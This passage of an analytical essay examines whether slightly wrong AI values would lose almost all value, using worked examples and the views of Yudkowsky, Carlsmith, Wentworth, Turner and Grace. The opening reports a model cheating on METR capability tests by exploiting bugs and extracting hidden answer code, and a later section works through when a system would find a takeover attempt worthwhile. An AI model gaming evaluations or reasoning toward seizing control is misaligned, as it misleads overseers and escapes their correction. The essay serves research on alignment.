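
Exploits also affect tests of what a model can do. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate the model's time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

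METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gives an estimate of 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting it as success gives an estimate of more than 270 hours. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating gives 71 hours, but the interval widens to between 13 and 11,400 hours because no data remain for several of the most informative long tasks. METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities.

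## Which kind of closeness the fragility of value argument needs

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Value is Fragile* (29 January 2009) is the best-known statement of the view that getting values slightly wrong would lose almost everything of value. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argues that the future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless it is shaped by a goal system that has inherited human morals in reliable detail.

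Yudkowsky gives three examples. In one, a mind has nearly all human values but lacks boredom, so it replays a single highly optimised experience until the end of time. In another, a mind values the feelings of discovery, love and friendship, but doesn't care whether there is any real discovery, lover or friend. In the last, a mind cares about everything except conscious experience, so it makes real discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy. He says he doesn't know whether this last mind is possible.

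We can set out the argument as three premises:

1. The system's values differ slightly from ours.
2. The system optimises strongly, and its values determine what happens.
3. Strong optimisation for slightly different values leads to a future with almost none of the value that ours could have had.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* supports the first premise by arguing that training guarantees systematic deviations from the intended objective, however well developers specify it. A model may be unable to represent the objective exactly, the data are finite, and training may not find the best model available. But these errors could be of any kind, and the third premise isn't true of every kind.

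Yudkowsky writes that value would survive the loss of some single components, but that there is more than one component whose loss alone would destroy all of it. In *In Praise of Boredom*, he names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the top three qualities whose individual loss would destroy most of the future's expected value. He adds that if an alien species evolved just these few qualities, we might even want to be friends with it. This suggests that large differences elsewhere might be tolerable. The argument therefore also needs a reason to expect that the system's errors will affect one of the critical components.

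### Four meanings of "slightly"

A short edit to a description of our values can lose all of the value or none of it. Leaving out one component of a hundred was disastrous when a world was only as good as its worst component, but it lost only 0.5 per cent of the value when utility was the sum of the components' square roots. Reversing the sign of the utility function is an even shorter edit and makes the optimiser choose the worst outcome, while doubling every utility is just as short and changes none of its choices. The length of an edit also depends on the language of the description, since a concept that takes one word in English may take a thousand lines of code.

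Optimising a utility function that agrees with the true one on familiar cases can also lose all the value, if the optimiser can reach unfamiliar cases. An average error of a thousandth of the range of utility can grow to the whole range if the optimiser makes some options a thousand times as likely as before.

Whether a similar ranking of policies keeps the loss small depends on how we measure similarity. Suppose a proxy ranks 1,000 options correctly, except that it puts the worst one first. Only 999 of the 499,500 pairs, or 0.2 per cent, are in the wrong order, but the optimiser picks the worst option instead of the best. A small STARC distance guarantees a small loss only if the constant K for the environment isn't too large.

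If the error is everywhere a small share of the range, the conclusion seems to be false, because the loss is at most 2ε.

However, the range may be the wrong thing to compare the error with. Suppose the best future is worth 100, an empty universe 0 and the worst future −9,900. An error of 50 is then half a per cent of the range, but the bound allows a loss of 100, the whole difference between the best future and an empty one. Since Yudkowsky's thesis is that the future would contain almost nothing of worth, the error has to be small compared with that difference.

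### Boredom and exchange rates

Suppose there are a million possible experiences, worth 0.9 to 1 each and 0.95 on average, and enough resources for a million experiences in total. If an experience has value only the first time, the best plan is to have each one once, for a total value of 950,000.

A utility function without boredom also assigns this plan 950,000. But it counts every repetition at full value, so it assigns 1,000,000 to a million repetitions of the best experience. An optimiser that uses this function therefore chooses the repetitions. Their proxy score is 5 per cent higher than the plan's, but their true value is 1 instead of 950,000.

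This proxy is exactly right about every plan without repetition, so it would do well in tests on ordinary lives, which rarely repeat an experience exactly. But its error on the plan it selects is 999,999, which is more than the value of the best plan. The proxy is close to the true utility function in that a short edit would add the missing boredom and the two agree on familiar cases, but its error is not small everywhere. It also meets Neth's proposed condition for optimisation to be worse than doing nothing, because almost any starting point is better than a world with no variety.

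The loss is smaller if repetitions have some value. If n repetitions are worth √n times as much as one, the optimiser's plan is worth 1,000, or 0.1 per cent of the best plan's value. If they are worth n^0.9 times as much, the optimiser's plan is worth about a quarter as much as the best.

Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent system need not want novelty, because most possible optimisers would explore only as much as is efficient and then repeat the best option they had found. He thinks humans want a steady trickle of novelty for its own sake because of the particular way they evolved.

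An optimiser with a slightly wrong exchange rate between two goods behaves very differently. Suppose it divides 100 units of a resource between goods x and y, the true utility is √x + √y, and the proxy gives y too much weight.

| Weight on y | Amounts of x and y | Share of the best utility lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 45, 55 | 0.1% |
| 1.2 | 41, 59 | 0.4% |
| 2 | 20, 80 | 5% |
| 10 | 1, 99 | 23% |

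Utility is nearly flat around the best plan, so a small shift in the amounts reduces it very little, and doubling a small error in the weight roughly quadruples the loss.

There is also a guarantee that doesn't need this flatness. Suppose true utility is a sum of contributions that are never negative, and the proxy multiplies each one by some factor between 1 and 1 + δ. Then û is always between u and (1 + δ)u, so

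u(chosen) ≥ û(chosen)/(1 + δ) ≥ û(best)/(1 + δ) ≥ u(best)/(1 + δ).

If the weights are up to 10 per cent too high, the optimiser gets at least 1/1.1 of the best possible utility, so it loses at most about 9 per cent. This guarantee holds however many options there are, but it requires the proxy to have the right form apart from its weights. The relief agency's proxy added food and water together when people needed both, so a nearly correct exchange rate didn't help. The guarantee also doesn't cover omissions, because a weight of zero is wrong by an infinite factor. In the example, leaving out boredom makes the value of repetition a million times too high.

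John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has sketched a general version of this contrast. Near the best state of the world, utility falls steeply in some directions and gently in others. If the loss is half the curvature times the square of the distance, moving one unit reduces utility by 0.005 in a direction with a curvature of 0.01, but by 5 in a direction with a curvature of 10. Values are fragile if the optimiser can move the world in the steep directions. Wentworth warns that this model has many problems. One is that it describes only states near the best one, and a million repetitions of one experience are far from it.

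### Very different values that cost little

Carlsmith (2024), in *Value fragility and AI takeover*, states the fragility claim for any two agents, human or not. The claim is that if their values on reflection differ slightly, we should expect a future optimised intensely for one agent's values to be worth little by the other's. An agent's values on reflection are roughly those it would endorse after thinking them through.

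This differs from the claim that people with slightly different psychologies would reach different values after reflection. Carlsmith's best guess is that this second claim is false. If many starting points lead to the same values, a system that starts with slightly wrong values can still reach the right ones. He also says he would not be surprised if the futures various other people would choose on reflection were pretty great by his own standards.

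Carlsmith gives several exceptions to value fragility. Some goals are easy to satisfy, such as making at least one paperclip. Some value systems are mainly about preventing something, such as suffering, and a universe full of paperclips may satisfy them well enough. An agent might also place some value on how things go by another agent's standards, which Carlsmith calls niceness.

How much we gain from an agent's niceness depends on how quickly its other goals reach diminishing returns. Suppose an agent divides all resources between its own goal, which gets a share x, and ours, which gets y, and gives ours a weight of only 0.01.

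| What the system maximises | Share of resources for our goal |
|---|---|
| x + 0.01y | 0% |
| √x + 0.01√y | 0.01% |
| ln x + 0.01 ln y | 1% |
| its own goal, fully met by 0.1% of resources, plus 0.01y | 99.9% |

In the last row, the system's main goal may have nothing in common with ours, but we lose almost nothing. Whether getting 1 per cent of the resources is a disaster depends on our values. We lose 99 per cent of the value if it grows in proportion to resources, but very little if a small part of the universe would give us nearly everything we want.

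Carlsmith adds that the nice agent must know how to help and must not mix in its own ideas of what is good for us. He thinks neither Yudkowsky's examples nor the usual abstract arguments about extreme optimisation are enough for working out when value fragility holds.

### Slightly wrong concepts

Maximising paperclips is also a misleading example of slightly wrong values, because it differs greatly from human values. Carlsmith suggests imagining a system that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest, but whose concepts of these are slightly off. Mild pursuit of two similar sets of values tends to lead to similar behaviour. The behaviour diverges only under some amount of extreme optimisation, and Carlsmith leaves open how much.

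Suppose an assistant writes several drafts of an answer, discards those it considers dishonest, and sends the one that seems most helpful. Its concept of honesty is slightly wrong, so one draft in 1,000 is misleading but passes. Suppose also that misleading drafts seem more helpful, because they can promise more. If the assistant writes one draft, it misleads the user 0.1 per cent of the time. This rises to about 10 per cent with 100 drafts, 63 per cent with 1,000, and more than 99.9 per cent with 10,000.

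If misleading drafts seemed no more helpful than honest ones, the figure would stay at about 0.1 per cent however many drafts the assistant wrote. The errors are equally frequent in both cases, so the difference comes from whether the search for helpfulness favours them.

Even in the bad case, the assistant only gives a misleading answer. For almost all value to be lost, the answer must have irreversible consequences, or the system must control much more than its answers. The same slightly wrong concepts could be tolerable in a chatbot but dangerous in a system that controls factories or laboratories, because a system with more ways to act has more chances to exploit the errors.

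### How much control the optimiser has

Alexander Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argues that people often disagree about fragility because they have different dynamics in mind. He treats fragility as how much a small change in the motives of the important actors alters the value of the outcome, given a starting state and a description of how events unfold. A maximiser and a quantiliser with the same flawed representation of human values could produce very different futures.

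Turner also points out that Yudkowsky's thesis, taken literally, is about what steers the future and doesn't mention a maximiser with a misprogrammed utility function. If nothing connected to human values steers the future, nothing will optimise it for those values. Concluding that the future would then be worthless requires a further argument, and Turner thinks the simplest one is about resources. A world that is decent by human standards uses resources that could serve many other purposes, and most of those purposes are best achieved by using the resources differently.

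Wentworth prefers to keep the dynamics out of the definition, so that one answer can serve many scenarios. He would ask under which measures of distance human values are fragile, and then which measure matters in a given scenario. In their discussion, the two agreed on a formulation close to the idea of regret: given what the optimiser can reach, when are the best outcomes under a perturbed utility function nearly the best under the original?

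Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, doubts the second premise. She thinks the usual examples assume that an AI system takes over the world quickly and keeps its values forever. If it instead becomes a large part of the world's systems and people can still modify or replace it, the outcome depends on how forcefully it pushes the world off course and how well people can resist. She notes that companies, political processes and many individuals already have aims that differ from broad human values, and that law and social pressure keep them roughly in line.

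For example, suppose AI systems cause a new loss each year equal to 2 per cent of the attainable value, and people repair a fifth of the accumulated loss each year, so that the loss settles at 10 per cent. If the growing influence of AI reduces the repair rate to a fiftieth each year, the loss rises towards 100 per cent, even though the systems' values are no worse than before. Grace thinks this depends on the relative sizes of real effects and says she has seen little analysis of them.

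A commenter on *On the fragility of values* makes a similar point about how systems acquire values. Someone who hears a 12-digit phone number once and then writes it down will probably make a mistake, but not if they write down each digit and can ask for corrections. On this view, the fragility comes from trying to specify all of human value in one attempt. People don't share exactly the same values, but they get along because they can tell each other when something is wrong.

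Error correction could even make the right values an attractor. A comment in the discussion *Fragility of value vs LLMs* considers a system whose goal is to do whatever people want. Such a system has a reason to learn more accurately what people want, so its values would improve over time. The comment adds that the system's first guess must be good enough that it doesn't kill everyone while it learns, and that the system must already understand that people want it to be honest and willing to shut down. On this argument, the system's starting values need not be exact, but nobody knows how close they must be.

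Carlsmith (2025) rejects the second premise as a description of what developers should build. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, written partly in reply to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he argues that AI systems with alien motivations can still follow instructions safely on the inputs that matter. He agrees that even minor flaws may be a problem in a system that optimises extremely hard for long-term outcomes. But he thinks developers don't need to build such systems, and he is less worried about systems with intermediate capabilities.

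Fragility can also affect whether a system tries to take control. Carlsmith observes that if taking over is easy and safe, a system may do it even if a future run by people would give it 99 per cent of what it wants. If the attempt might fail, it matters how much the system values the alternative. Suppose success is worth 100 to the system, failure 0, and a future run by people 99. The attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success exceeds 99 per cent. If values are fragile in both directions, so that the future run by people is worth only 1 to the system, a chance of just over 1 per cent is enough. Carlsmith suggests that people could make the alternative more attractive by credibly committing to share power.

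### Closeness where nobody has checked

The 2ε bound refutes the fragility argument only if the error is small at every option, including those that only a powerful optimiser would find. Wentworth proves the bound and concludes that Goodhart problems are about generalisation, not approximation. When optimisation goes badly wrong, the proxy has usually failed outside the region where people tested it.

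His essay *Why Agent Foundations?* describes two ways this could happen when people train a system by labelling outcomes as good or bad. They may label some bad outcomes as good, so that the system learns to produce outcomes that merely look good. Or the labels may be perfect, but the system learns a goal that matches them only in training. Evolution, for example, selected people for reproduction, but people in a new environment use condoms. In both cases the results look fine at first, so good behaviour under ordinary conditions is weak evidence that the values are right.

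Wentworth also argues that some formulations survive strong optimisation. Suppose engineers design a device whose radio leakage has zero correlation with its internal signals. An adversary may still recover information from more complicated statistics. For example, if the internal signal is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and the device leaks its square, the correlation is zero, but the leak shows whether the signal is 0. If the engineers instead ensure zero mutual information between the leakage and the signals, no analysis of the leakage alone can reveal anything about the signals. Wentworth hopes to find similarly robust formulations of concepts such as goals and human values.

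No finite sample can establish that mutual information is zero, as a critic pointed out, but engineers also know how they built the device, and a thick enough lead wall can bring the leakage within an acceptable tolerance. Establishing a uniform bound on a learned proxy would require similar knowledge about human values and large neural networks, which nobody has.

Wentworth raises the further difficulty that, in sufficiently strange circumstances, there may be no clear fact about what a person's values imply. If so, the true utility u is undefined for some options, and so is the error. This is a problem for both sides, because we also can't say that a future would be worthless if its true utility is undefined. It matters less for Yudkowsky's examples, since most people have an opinion about a universe that endlessly repeats one experience.

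To get evidence about whether the error stays small, researchers could take tasks where they can check true utility and search for options that have low true utility but a high proxy score, increasing the power of the search by several orders of magnitude. It supports the optimists if the largest error levels off at a small share of the range, but if the error keeps growing, the bound does not show that the loss will be small.

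When researchers can't check the true utility of options, they can compare two independently trained proxies on the options that one of them selects. If the proxies' scores for an option differ by D, at least one is wrong by D/2 or more. Large disagreements would therefore prove that at least one proxy is not close to the true utility function everywhere. Agreement would be weaker evidence, because both proxies could make the same mistake.

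### Do learned values leave out whole dimensions?

Yudkowsky's examples leave out an entire value, as a person might when writing a list. Grace argues that systems that learn from data don't usually make such mistakes. Someone describing a face in words may forget to mention nostrils, but a machine-learning system's model of a face, though imperfect, will probably include them. She expects values learned this way to be much less destructive than values people write down, even if somewhat wrong.

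Repetitive text bores people, so a model trained on their judgements would probably learn to score repetition low. But it might learn to reward the wrong kind of novelty. The digits of pi never settle into a repeating pattern, and random static is always changing, yet a universe full of either would be as dull as one full of paperclips. The model could therefore include something like boredom and still fail in the same way.

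Wentworth replied to Grace that two sets of values that look similar to a person may be very different in a network's internal representation, and vice versa. He added that nobody knows which measure of distance is relevant. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, answered that machine learning seems good at learning such measures, and he expected vision models trained on richer data to acquire roughly the human concept of a tree. Wentworth accepted this for trees but not for values, arguing that nobody can say precisely what values are or check whether a system has learned them.

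Shah and Wentworth were answering different questions. Shah wanted to predict what will probably happen, whereas Wentworth thought that a system is useless for safety unless someone can verify that it is safe. A person could consistently believe that learned values will probably turn out well and that nobody can rely on them yet.

One way to test Grace's example of faces is to find the image that a classifier rates as most facelike and see whether it looks like a face. When researchers optimise an image only to activate part of a network as strongly as possible, they tend to get noise and meaningless high-frequency patterns. Modern image generators produce convincing faces, but they mostly imitate the images they learned from instead of searching for the highest possible score. A system's concept of a face can therefore be good enough for imitation but not for unrestricted maximisation.

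Experiments on language models give similar evidence. The learned reward models that Gao and colleagues tested did not omit any obvious component of quality, but the gold score still fell after enough optimisation. That counts against the hope that learning from data is enough on its own. It doesn't show that almost all value would be lost, because the gold score rose at first and the researchers could have stopped optimising at the peak.

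A more direct test would show which kind of error a learned proxy makes. Researchers could take outcomes that people rate highly, reduce one attribute at a time towards its minimum while holding the others fixed, and compare the fall in the proxy's score with the fall in people's ratings. If the score falls 80 per cent as much as the ratings, the proxy has a wrong exchange rate, and the loss is likely to be moderate. If the score hardly falls, the proxy has left out the attribute, and strong optimisation may eliminate it. Researchers would need to repeat the test on outcomes that strong optimisation produces, since a proxy may respond correctly to repetition in a short text but not respond to it elsewhere.

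This would work for variety, and perhaps for sympathy, but it is much less likely to work for consciousness, because raters might be unable to tell a conscious being from a convincing imitation.
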